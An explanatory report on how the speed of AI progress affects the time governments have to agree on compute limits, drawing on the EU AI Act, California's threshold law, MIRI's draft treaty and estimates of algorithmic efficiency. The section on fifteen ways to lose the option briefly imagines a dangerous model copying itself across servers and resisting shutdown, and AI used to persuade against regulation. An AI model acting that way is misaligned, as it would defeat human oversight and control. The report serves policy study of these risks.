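# Whether faster AI progress would shorten or lengthen the time governments have to agree on compute regulation

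## What would governments have to agree on?

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Most of it comes from specialised chips in data centres. Compute regulation uses law to control who may have those chips, how many, and for what purpose. Proposals range from requiring developers to tell a regulator about large training runs to banning such runs worldwide. The stricter proposals need several governments to act together, because if one country stops its own developers, those in other countries can continue. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. It estimates that if the US and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere,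 the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Governments can agree on compute regulation only during the agreement period, when enough of them want limits and the limits would still work. Rapid AI progress could start this period sooner by alarming politicians and the public, but it could also end it sooner by making training cheaper, spreading chips and strengthening the incentive to race. Whether governments would have more or less time depends on whether the start or the end of the period moves more.

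### Why regulate chips?

In training, a computer works through a large body of data and repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The usual measure of a training run is its total number of arithmetic operations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). This total is roughly the number of chips, times the operations each can perform per second, times the share of that speed the chips reach in practice, times the length of the run in seconds.

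Regulators and researchers often use Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, as a yardstick. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, working in a low-precision number format at half their top speed, would need 7.3 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24. On the same assumptions, 10^26 FLOP would take them two centuries, and a developer who wanted to finish in three months would need about 13,000 chips.

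Regulators can get hold of those 13,000 chips because chips are physical objects that somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and supply with electricity. Model parameters and training methods are harder to control, since anyone with a copy of the parameters can duplicate the file and a researcher can publish a better method. Few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has around 90 percent of the market for making their most advanced processors. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines this work requires, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. Scher and colleagues, who give these figures, add that China has an emerging domestic supply chain.

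FLOP is still only a stand-in for what a model can do, which is what governments care about. Nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it, so governments regulate compute, which they can measure in advance. FLOP becomes a less accurate stand-in over time because algorithmic progress (improvement in training methods) lowers the compute that a given capability needs. Limits on training compute also leave out inference, the use of a model after training. Once somebody has trained a dangerous model, a limit on training comes too late, and governments would have to monitor what people do with existing models. Scher and colleagues expect that to be much more invasive than monitoring training, and perhaps impossible.

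### From reporting to export controls

Reporting is the least demanding requirement for a developer. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP (ai-act-law.eu). The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or foreseeing that it will (AlgeriaTech, *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*), and it takes on extra duties for what the Act calls systemic risk. The rules for these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to the timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The EU's 2026 amendments postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but not the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

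The 10^25 threshold is in dispute. The Commission can change it without new legislation, and must do so when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany pushed for a higher figure to spare local firms. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to an update. Cheaper training is an argument for raising the threshold, because more firms cross it, but also for lowering it, because the models just under it become more capable.

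American thresholds have been ten times higher. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025. California then adopted the same threshold in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which was signed in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. The act requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to publish safety information and report serious incidents to the state, with further duties for the largest companies.

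Audits go further than reporting because an outsider checks the developer's claims. Six companies that signed a voluntary accord with the White House, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The commitment has no compute threshold and applies to the signatories regardless of the size of their training runs. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments could impose constraints on frontier development that outsiders can verify and independently audit.

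Licensing puts the burden on the developer, who may not start a training run until an authority approves it. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets out a detailed version that would require written approval for every training run above 10^22 FLOP.

Export controls, which withhold the hardware itself, are the only form of compute restriction that a government can impose on a rival without the rival's consent, but they do not limit the exporter's own training runs. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the US. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the aim was to stop Chinese firms from using American chips through data centres in third countries. Beijing threatened countermeasures.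 China can still buy chips up to Nvidia's H200 under licence, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

### A draft treaty with a cap

A cap forbids training AI with more than a set amount of compute. The most detailed proposal for an international cap is the draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US research group. They want governments to stop work towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until it is safe to proceed, which they think could take decades.

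The US and China would run the agreement. At first they alone would sit on its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that handles daily business. The head of that body could change a compute threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval. The drafters gave this official unusual discretion for a treaty because they expect the right thresholds to change.

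The core of the draft is a ban on new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit to leave room for algorithmic progress, and they count between 50 and 100 models that already exceeded it by mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier that year, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. No government could recall many of these models, because their parameters are public. The draft therefore sets a separate cap of 10^23 FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement.

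For training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code, give inspectors supervised access to its data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques from an approved list. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train without permission, and the technical body could make exceptions above the limits for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

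The table compares these levels with the existing legal thresholds. Scher and colleagues give the times for 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and the other times are scaled proportionally from those.

| Training compute | Where | Consequence for the developer | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty | Prior approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
| 10^23 FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on further training of older models | About 10 weeks |
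| 10^24 FLOP | Draft treaty | Ban on new training runs | 2 years |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Notification and systemic-risk duties | 20 years |
| 10^26 FLOP | California law | Published safety information, incident reports | 200 years |

The treaty would ban training runs a tenth the size of those that the EU only requires developers to report, which shows how far current law is from such a cap.

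Under the treaty, the largest cluster that anyone could keep outside monitoring would be 16 H100s, or other chips of equal capacity. That many cost around $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Each country would have 120 days from the treaty's entry into force to find every larger cluster on its territory, register it and house it in a facility open to inspectors. Big data centres could stay where they are. Owners of small clusters would keep their chips, but might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely. After that, governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

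An unmonitored cluster of the permitted size would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough to deter anyone from trying to break the ban on training at that scale with hidden hardware. The 10^23 FLOP cap on further training of older models looks weaker, because the same cluster would reach it in about ten weeks. The draft would have to rely on whistleblowers and intelligence work to catch violations of that cap.

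Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think that a site with 100,000 H100s is very hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably locate one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They also consider staging the declarations, with ten days for the largest sites and a further thirty for the next tier, but note that this would give governments more opportunity to hide chips. New chips would be tracked from the factory onwards, and sales to countries outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial.

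Inspectors would then have to check what the chips in declared facilities are doing. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables would let an operator run existing models while effectively preventing it from training new ones. Inspectors could also use cameras, measure power draw and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether the results match. If these checks did not give enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Tamper-resistant monitoring built into the chips would make much physical inspection unnecessary, but it is years away.

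The draft's limit on research is the part most likely to offend scientists. A cap on compute alone would gradually become less effective, because developers could keep improving their methods and get more out of each permitted operation. The draft therefore restricts research into more capable or more efficient general-purpose training, into training spread across many small sites, and into better AI chips and ways of making them. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. They concede that a handful of people developing an alternative approach on ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

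A government that suspected cheating could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so the US and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. The drafters respond that both countries would keep spying on each other anyway, and that the treaty would forbid them to interfere with each other's satellites and other remote sensing. Remedies against a proven violator would range from sanctions to sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres.

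Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign the draft agreement, and they list its drawbacks, including lost benefits from better AI and the end of the American lead. They argue that the draft would have worked technically if governments had adopted it then, and that delay makes it less likely to work. For it to work, governments must be able to find the chips, inspectors must be able to tell training from inference, and the research community must be small enough to watch. A reporting rule needs far less, so the time to agree on a cap could run out while governments still have plenty of time to agree on notification or audits.

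### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No international agreement limits training compute as of December 2026. The EU threshold comes closest because it binds companies across 27 countries, but a developer that crosses it is still allowed to continue training.

The US and China have talked about AI several times this year without reaching compute limits. In September their presidents agreed on a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent's account in The Straits Times. China's official summary of that meeting did not mention AI chips, Head Topics reports.

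A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and the UK, signed the San Francisco Declaration. According to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), they committed to protecting the technologies and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to relying less on suppliers they do not trust. Cooperation on chip supply could one day help governments track chips, but for now the declaration is meant to secure access to compute for its signatories, which do not include China.

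### Two meanings of rapid progress

"Rapid AI progress" can mean short timelines, where AI soon reaches some important level, or a fast takeoff, where it improves very quickly after that. A common reference point for both is the automation of AI research, because AI systems that improve AI could start a feedback loop. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research run from 2028 to 2033. On takeoff speed, they warn that automated research might then produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years.

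The draft treaty is meant to put a halt in place before anyone builds AI that can automate AI research, so its deadline depends on when that automation would arrive. If governments miss the deadline, the time they have left depends on takeoff speed, which is how fast AI improves after that point. If automation comes in 2028 and progress afterwards is gradual, governments would have little time to prepare but might then have years to watch the effects and respond. If it comes in 2033 and takeoff lasts a few months, they would have over six years beforehand to train inspectors and develop monitoring. But a government that waited for automation before acting could use up most of the remaining time on the 120 days that the draft allows for gathering the chips.

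## What opens and closes the period for agreement?

The period for agreement starts when enough governments want compute limits and ends when limits can no longer work. If enough governments want limits only after that point, there is no period for agreement.

The number of governments that need to agree depends on where developers could move. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) treats it as likely that every state able to host frontier AI development would sign. Few states can host it now. In *Geopolitics of AI*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that since 2022 about 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and 10 percent in China. An agreement between those two would cover most of the world's AI chips, but they would still have to bring in the countries that host the rest.

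Governments must also want limits more than they want to get ahead of their rivals. In the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a moratorium is in a state's self-interest once the harm from losing control of AI is large enough relative to the other stakes. Governments may not believe the harm would be that large until a disaster happens. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) describes how a crisis could lead to global coordination, and the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* suggests that serious cooperation might become feasible only after serious incidents.

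The end of the period is harder to date, because enforcing limits usually becomes more expensive and intrusive before it becomes impossible. Governments might stop searching for small hidden clusters because of the cost, long before the search was hopeless. The period also ends later for a reporting rule than for a cap.

### Capability and the calendar

Some of the causes depend on how capable AI is, so faster progress brings them forward. Politicians become alarmed when AI does something frightening, AI systems automate AI research once they are good enough at it, and models become dangerous at some level of ability. Other causes depend on calendar time. The US will elect a president in November 2028 however capable AI is by then, chip factories take years to build, and hardware spreads gradually as people buy, resell and smuggle it.

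The two kinds of cause overlap, because better AI increases demand for chips. The total computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. But the largest data centres take just under two years to go from empty land to operation, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a sudden doubling in the speed of AI progress would not halve that time.

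Growing stocks of chips could end an agreement over time, even if AI stopped improving. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower six months behind it. Both pause their work on more capable AI but keep adding chips. If the follower secretly resumed work on the first day of the pause, it would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader would have up to 12 months to notice and restart. If the follower waited a year before cheating, it would have more chips and need only 8.6 months to catch up, and if it waited two years, it would need 5.7 months.

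As this response time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring to deter cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating without being caught, and 1.0 for an open race. If monitoring detects cheating at an average rate of *m* times a month, the chance that cheating goes undetected for *w* months is e^(−*mw*). Cheating is no longer worthwhile once *m* reaches 0.383/*w*. But neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing, which at Gan's assumed price buys a detection rate of at most 0.056 a month. Both conditions can be met only while *w* is at least 6.9 months, and the follower's catch-up time falls below that threshold 18.9 months into the pause. Halving the price of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling the price rules out an agreement from the start.

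Gan says that no evidence guides some of these payoffs, so the dates are only illustrations. The assumed growth in compute, a doubling every six months, is more realistic. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew at about that rate, fourfold a year, in 2024 and 2025, and that the world's stock grew a little more slowly, tripling in 2025. But developers might not keep buying chips at that rate during a pause. If a treaty also slowed their purchases, the agreement in Gan's model would last longer.

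### An invented example

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of cause combine. Suppose AI capability is measured in points and stands at 85 at the start of 2026. Enough governments want limits when it reaches 100. Limits stop working when it reaches 130, or at the start of 2031 because chips have spread too widely, whichever comes first.

| Progress per year | Governments want limits | Limits fail | Reason for failure | Agreement period |
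|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | Start of 2029 | Start of 2031 | Chip spread | 2 years |
| 10 points | Mid-2027 | Mid-2030 | Capability | 3 years |
| 15 points | Start of 2027 | Start of 2029 | Capability | 2 years |
| 30 points | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Capability | 1 year |

Governments have the most time to agree when AI progresses at a moderate pace. If capability rises 5 points a year, they become worried so late that the spread of chips leaves them only two years to agree. If it rises 30 points a year, they become worried within months but have only a year before capability passes 130.

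If progress is *r* points a year, governments want limits after 15/*r* years, and capability makes those limits ineffective after 45/*r* years. At 3 points a year or less, the period for agreement never starts, because chips have already spread too far by the time governments want limits. Between 3 and 9 points a year, chip spread ends the period at five years, so it lasts 5 − 15/*r* years and faster progress lengthens it. Above 9 points a year, capability ends the period first, so it lasts 30/*r* years and faster progress shortens it. The period is longest at exactly 9 points a year, when it lasts three years and four months.

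Suppose governments need 2.5 years from when they first want an agreement to reach one and put it into force. Of the four speeds in the table, only 10 points a year gives them enough time, though any speed between 6 and 12 points would. At 5 and 15 points, the period is six months too short. If officials had prepared a draft beforehand and needed only 1.5 years, any speed between about 4.3 and 20 points would give them enough time.

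A middling pace has an advantage only if limits can fail for either reason. Without the 2031 deadline, slower progress would always give more time, with 5 points a year giving six years. Faster progress would always give more time if chip spread were the only threat. The advantage also depends on political will being tied to capability. If an election produced that will at the start of 2029 regardless of capability, 10 points a year would leave 18 months and 15 points would leave no time.

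The example also assumes a steady pace. If AI progressed at 5 points a year up to 100 and then at 30 points a year, the period would last one year instead of two. If it progressed at 15 points a year up to 100 and then slowed to 7.5, the period would last four years, longer than any steady pace allows. Governments would therefore have the most time to agree if AI improved quickly until they became worried and slowly afterwards. A fast takeoff that began just after they became worried would shorten that time.

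### Fifteen ways to lose the option

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives the fullest list of ways in which limits could stop working. Barnett asks whether governments that came to see further AI development as unacceptably risky could still restrict it, using the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues as the model for those restrictions. The paper, which he presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, is a conceptual analysis. It gives no probabilities or dates, and its ratings of how easily governments could reverse each development are his own judgement.

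He sorts fifteen pathways into four groups. The table's last column, which is an addition to his scheme, gives the main driver of each pathway.

| Group | Pathway | Reversibility (Barnett) | Main driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Governments cannot track existing chips | Difficult | Calendar |
| Hardware | Governments cannot track new chip production | Difficult | Calendar |
| Hardware | Operators defeat chip monitoring | Reversible | Policy |
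| Thresholds | Developers train across many small sites | Difficult | AI progress |
| Thresholds | Algorithmic progress continues | Almost impossible | AI progress |
| Thresholds | New methods need far less training compute | Almost impossible | AI progress |
| Thresholds | Restrictions on research fail | Difficult | Mixed |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops a catastrophically dangerous model | Almost impossible | AI progress |
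| Dangerous models | Someone releases or steals such a model | Almost impossible | AI progress |
| Dangerous models | A model that can survive on its own gets loose | Almost impossible | AI progress |
| Politics | Society depends on AI and supports its development | Difficult | Mixed |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence | Reversible | Mixed |
| Politics | States refuse international verification | Reversible | Policy |
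| Politics | States will not enforce the rules | Reversible | Policy |
| Politics | Geopolitics changes | Difficult | Calendar |

Barnett considers chips already in circulation harder to deal with than new ones. Smugglers leave no records, governments might stockpile chips before a ban, and armed forces might refuse to open their data centres. Even an honest government would have to convince its rivals that it had no hidden chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about 3 percent of the world's stock.

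Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, which should help. Five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. But total compute tripled in 2025, so the amount held outside those companies must have at least doubled that year.

New chips are easier to track because so few factories make them, and China is unlikely to change that soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading chip company, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

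Once chips are in registered data centres, inspectors have to trust the equipment that monitors them. If they cannot, Barnett writes, governments might have to switch the chips off and lose the benefits of existing AI as well. His colleagues are working on the problem. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its workshop papers describes a method by Rahman and Tajdari that detects training from a chip's power and memory use, without reading what is on the chip.

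Compute thresholds fail if developers can train dangerous models below the threshold or on clusters too small for inspectors to watch. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, calculates that less than $2 million of unmonitored hardware could exceed the draft treaty's cap, compared with $3.8 billion for California's much higher threshold. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, shrinking their permitted size or searching internet traffic for signs of training.

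Algorithmic progress is harder to counter, because estimates of how much it cuts the compute needed for a given capability range from 3 to 60 times a year. Barnett thinks compute regulation would probably be infeasible if this continued until one consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. He calls entirely new methods a more speculative possibility. Today's "reasoning" models already become more capable by running for longer, and if inference alone could make a model dangerous, governments might have to monitor inference too. The draft treaty restricts research to prevent these developments, but the restrictions might fail if researchers moved abroad or states ran secret programmes, and they would be much less effective once AI could do the research.

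Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, could substantially help to build a model that can, or could be modified to do either. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the leading open models fit into about one terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model is gone. A public release would be worse, because anyone with a small cluster could then run the model. In the most extreme case, a dangerous model could copy itself from server to server and resist attempts to shut it down.

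Political changes could also make governments less likely to agree on limits. People may come to rely on AI at work and at home, and investors will have put large sums into its continued improvement. AI companies will lobby against restrictions, possibly with the help of persuasive AI. Major powers may refuse intrusive inspections, though Barnett points out that the US and the Soviet Union accepted them at nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Leaders may be unwilling to punish violators. A war between the US and China could prevent talks, and if more countries become AI powers, more governments would have to agree.

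Many of these problems aggravate one another. Barnett's chart of their interactions contains 47 links, nine of which lead to the development of a dangerous model. Many others make states more likely to refuse verification. Some links form loops. In one, states refuse verification, so restrictions on research fail. Researchers then find ways to train across small sites, verification has to become more intrusive to catch them, and states have more reason to refuse it.

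Barnett considers five developments almost impossible to reverse, and AI progress drives all of them. He considers developments driven by the calendar difficult to reverse, and those that depend on policy reversible. If he is right, governments could delay the calendar deadline with difficulty, for example by collecting scattered chips, but could do little about the capability deadline once it had passed. In the invented example, delaying the spread of chips from 2031 to 2033 would double the agreement period from two years to four at 5 points a year, but would add nothing at 15 points a year.

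Barnett's chart is less useful for judging when the agreement period starts, because it shows only how one problem causes or worsens another. It has no link from a frightening model to a government that wants limits. He mentions such effects in passing, such as when he says that job losses or misuse could weaken public support for AI. Their timing is crucial, because if only a catastrophically dangerous model could cause an incident bad enough to persuade governments, they would start to want limits just as the limits became hardest to apply. They would have time to agree only if weaker models had alarmed them first.

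### Would governments see the end coming?

Barnett argues that governments would get no reliable warning before they lost the option. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to tell whether a system could drive dangerous AI development by itself. Nor does anyone know, before a system is trained, what it will be able to do. He concludes that governments should act early.

The claim is too strong for hardware. Researchers can roughly count chips and work out how many it would take to break a given cap. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million chips have been smuggled into China, so governments would have only a rough idea of the size of the problem. Even the low estimate is over twenty times the roughly 13,000 chips that could perform 10^26 FLOP in three months. The smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, though, and Beijing could probably find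 a lot of them if it joined a treaty. As algorithms improved, a smaller number of chips would be enough to matter.

Governments might also get some warning before the release of a dangerous open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that open-weight models are six to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. If that gap lasted, officials who learned of a dangerous closed model would have about half a year before the public could download an equivalent, provided nobody stole the closed model first.

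Barnett's claim is most convincing when applied to training the first dangerous model. Scher and colleagues also say that the field cannot reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, but they wrote from the same institute, MIRI, so this is not independent support. MIRI also takes a strong position on policy. According to the *Summary* (2026) of its report on AI governance and extinction, the only acceptable course is to build the means to restrict AI development and then probably use them for a long halt. Barnett may still be right, but his broad definition of danger places the point of no return earlier than a narrower one would.

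His own advice also implies that partial signals exist. He wants developers to report their systems' capabilities, especially progress in automating AI research, and such reports would be of little use if they gave no sign of approaching danger. Governments could probably tell they were getting closer to the limit without knowing how close they were.

That uncertainty reduces the time governments have on average. Suppose progress in the invented example runs at 10 points a year, and limits are equally likely to fail at 110 points or at 150. Governments would have one year if limits failed at 110, and only three and a half if they failed at 150, because chip spread would still end the period in 2031. The average is two and a quarter years, compared with three when limits were certain to fail at 130. Governments that needed two and a half years to agree would have an even chance of being too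 late.

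## How fast would compute limits stop working?

Algorithmic progress probably sets the nearest deadline for compute limits. It lowers the compute needed to train a dangerous model, until somebody could do it on chips that no inspector is watching. A simple formula gives the time left:

years left = ln(C/M) / ln(g)

A compute limit stops working once a dangerous model needs no more compute than M, the largest training run possible on unmonitored chips. If the model would need C today and that requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, it will need C/g^t after t years. When C is 1,000 times M, governments have 6.3 years if g is 3, 3.9 years if g is 6, and 1.7 years if g is 60.

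A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could perform about 10^24 FLOP in two years. If a dangerous model needed 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's reporting threshold, C/M would be 1,000. Nobody knows the real requirement. If it were 10^26 FLOP instead, governments would lose 2.1 years with AI progress at 3x a year, but less than seven months at 60x.

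The formula gives the date when a cheat could start such a run, and the run would take another two years. The cheat would finish sooner by waiting longer for improved methods and then training for less time. The total time is shortest when the run lasts 1/ln(g) years, which is eleven months at 3x and three months at 60x. With 16 H100s and a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today, the cheat would finish after 7.9 years at 3x and 2.4 years at 60x.

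Better hardware shortens these times a little if the cheater has a fixed budget instead of a fixed number of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar improves about 1.3x a year. Multiplying g by 1.3 cuts the time from 6.3 years to 5.1 at the slow end and makes almost no difference at the fast end.

### Estimates of the yearly gain

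Published estimates of g run from about 2x to 60x, largely because researchers have measured different things. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers models from 2012 to 2023. It uses a scaling law, an equation for how a model's prediction error L falls as the model gets more parameters (N) and more training data (D):

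L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially with the release date. Their central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given error fell by a factor of 3 each year. They studied only pre-training, the first stage of training, and not post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and reason.

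*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho, Denain and colleagues, combines many tests into a single capability score. It models the score as k × ln(training compute) + b, where b stands for the quality of a model's algorithms. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k, which comes from only three families of models. Depending on the family used, the estimated reduction ranges from none to 50x a year.

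The 60x figure comes from Scher, the draft treaty's first author, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several capability levels, he found the models that set new records for reaching it with the least training compute, and drew a line through those records. The lines cover 2023 to 2025, and their median slope is 16x a year. A mean that gives more weight to the levels he trusts most is almost 60x.

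Critics who replied to Scher's full post thought the method was unreliable because the lines for individual levels ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year. One said that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 and Grok 3, made later ones look good. Scher removed both, and the mean dropped to 44x while the median stayed at 16x. It is harder to answer the objections that developers may train newer models to do well on the tests and that reasoning models score higher partly because they use more inference. Scher's overall estimate is 20x, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 200x. When asked how much less compute one score would need a year later, his main critic gave a figure that works out to about 13x, so they disagreed more about the method than about what would happen.

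Ho has since raised his estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he reviews the competing figures and guesses 10x a year for all stages of training, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. He also thinks better data explains much of the gain. One way to get better data is distillation, in which a large model generates training material for a smaller one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. Distillation seems to need so little compute because researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model.

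Efficiency gains also depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 72 percent of the efficiency gain at 2023 compute levels (on a logarithmic scale) to the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which today's language models use. The transformer's advantage grows with scale, from 6.3x at 10^15 FLOP to 26x at 3 × 10^16 in their experiments. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives an efficiency gain of about 2.2x a year, but the experiments stopped at 10^18, so this is a very long extrapolation.

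The table applies the formula to each estimate. The ranges are not strictly comparable, because some are statistical intervals and others are personal judgements.

| Method | Gain per year | Range | Years left if C/M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small experiments, extended to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2x | Not given | 8.6 |
| Scaling law, pre-training only, 2012–2023 | 3x | 1.5x–64x | 6.3 (17 to 1.7) |
| Capability score against compute | 6x | 1x–50x | 3.9 (no end to 1.8) |
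| Ho's overall guess, February 2026 | 10x | 2x–50x | 3.0 (10 to 1.8) |
| Record-setting models, median | 16x | Not given | 2.5 |
| Scher's overall guess, December 2025 | 20x | 2x–200x | 2.3 (10 to 1.3) |
| Record-setting models, weighted mean | 60x | Not given | 1.7 |

Newer work has not settled the question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 2x to 6x, citing a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) looks at the price of using a model of fixed ability, which has fallen by between 9x and 900x a year. After adjusting for cheaper hardware and other factors, the part of that fall due to algorithms is close to the pre-training rate.

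The right estimate for a treaty depends on whether anyone has already trained a dangerous model. Scher measured catch-up, the rate at which later developers reproduce what a leading developer has already achieved. These later developers know it can be done and can often learn from the leader's outputs. If governments stop everyone before the first dangerous model, a cheat has no such model to copy, so lower estimates of roughly 3x to 10x a year seem more suitable. On the assumed margin of 1,000, that would leave three to six years. Once a dangerous model exists, anyone with access to it could learn from it, and the higher estimates become more relevant.

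An enforced cap might slow g by preventing gains that appear only in very large training runs. But Ho points out that in the year before he wrote, capabilities improved without much growth in training compute, so governments shouldn't count on this slowdown.

### Who benefits from cheaper training?

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two results of cheaper training. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. A small developer can therefore match last year's best models while the largest developers use the same improvements to build better ones.

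Pilz and colleagues conclude that dangerous capabilities will probably appear first in the models of the companies that spend the most, then spread to others. These companies' lead grows if they increase spending faster than others or keep their best methods secret. It shrinks where performance has a ceiling, since a leader close to perfect accuracy has little left to gain. It also shrinks if the leader publishes a model's parameters, because others then don't have to pay for training.

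Both effects weaken a cap. The access effect brings a dangerous model within reach of hidden clusters, which is the case the formula describes. The performance effect makes legal training runs more dangerous. If efficiency improves 10x a year, then after two years a developer who obeyed a cap of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would take 10^26 FLOP today. Inspectors would at least know about that run, and the draft treaty would have required their approval.

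### More inference and scattered training

A model trained below a compute threshold may perform as well as one trained above it if it uses enough inference compute on each problem. This lowers C in the formula.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute tenfold by using roughly 10 to 100 times more training compute. If the trade works equally well in reverse, a tenfold increase in inference compute would cut the margin of 1,000 to between 10 and 100. At 6x a year, that would leave 1.3 to 2.6 years instead of 3.9.

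More inference needs more chips, though. Barnett notes that dangerous amounts of inference might be possible only on large clusters, which a treaty would already monitor. But Scher thinks running a model on a given task usually costs too little to stop anyone with a moderate budget. One critic replied that the cost does matter for the hardest tasks models can do now. If Scher is right, a limit on training would have to leave a wider safety margin.

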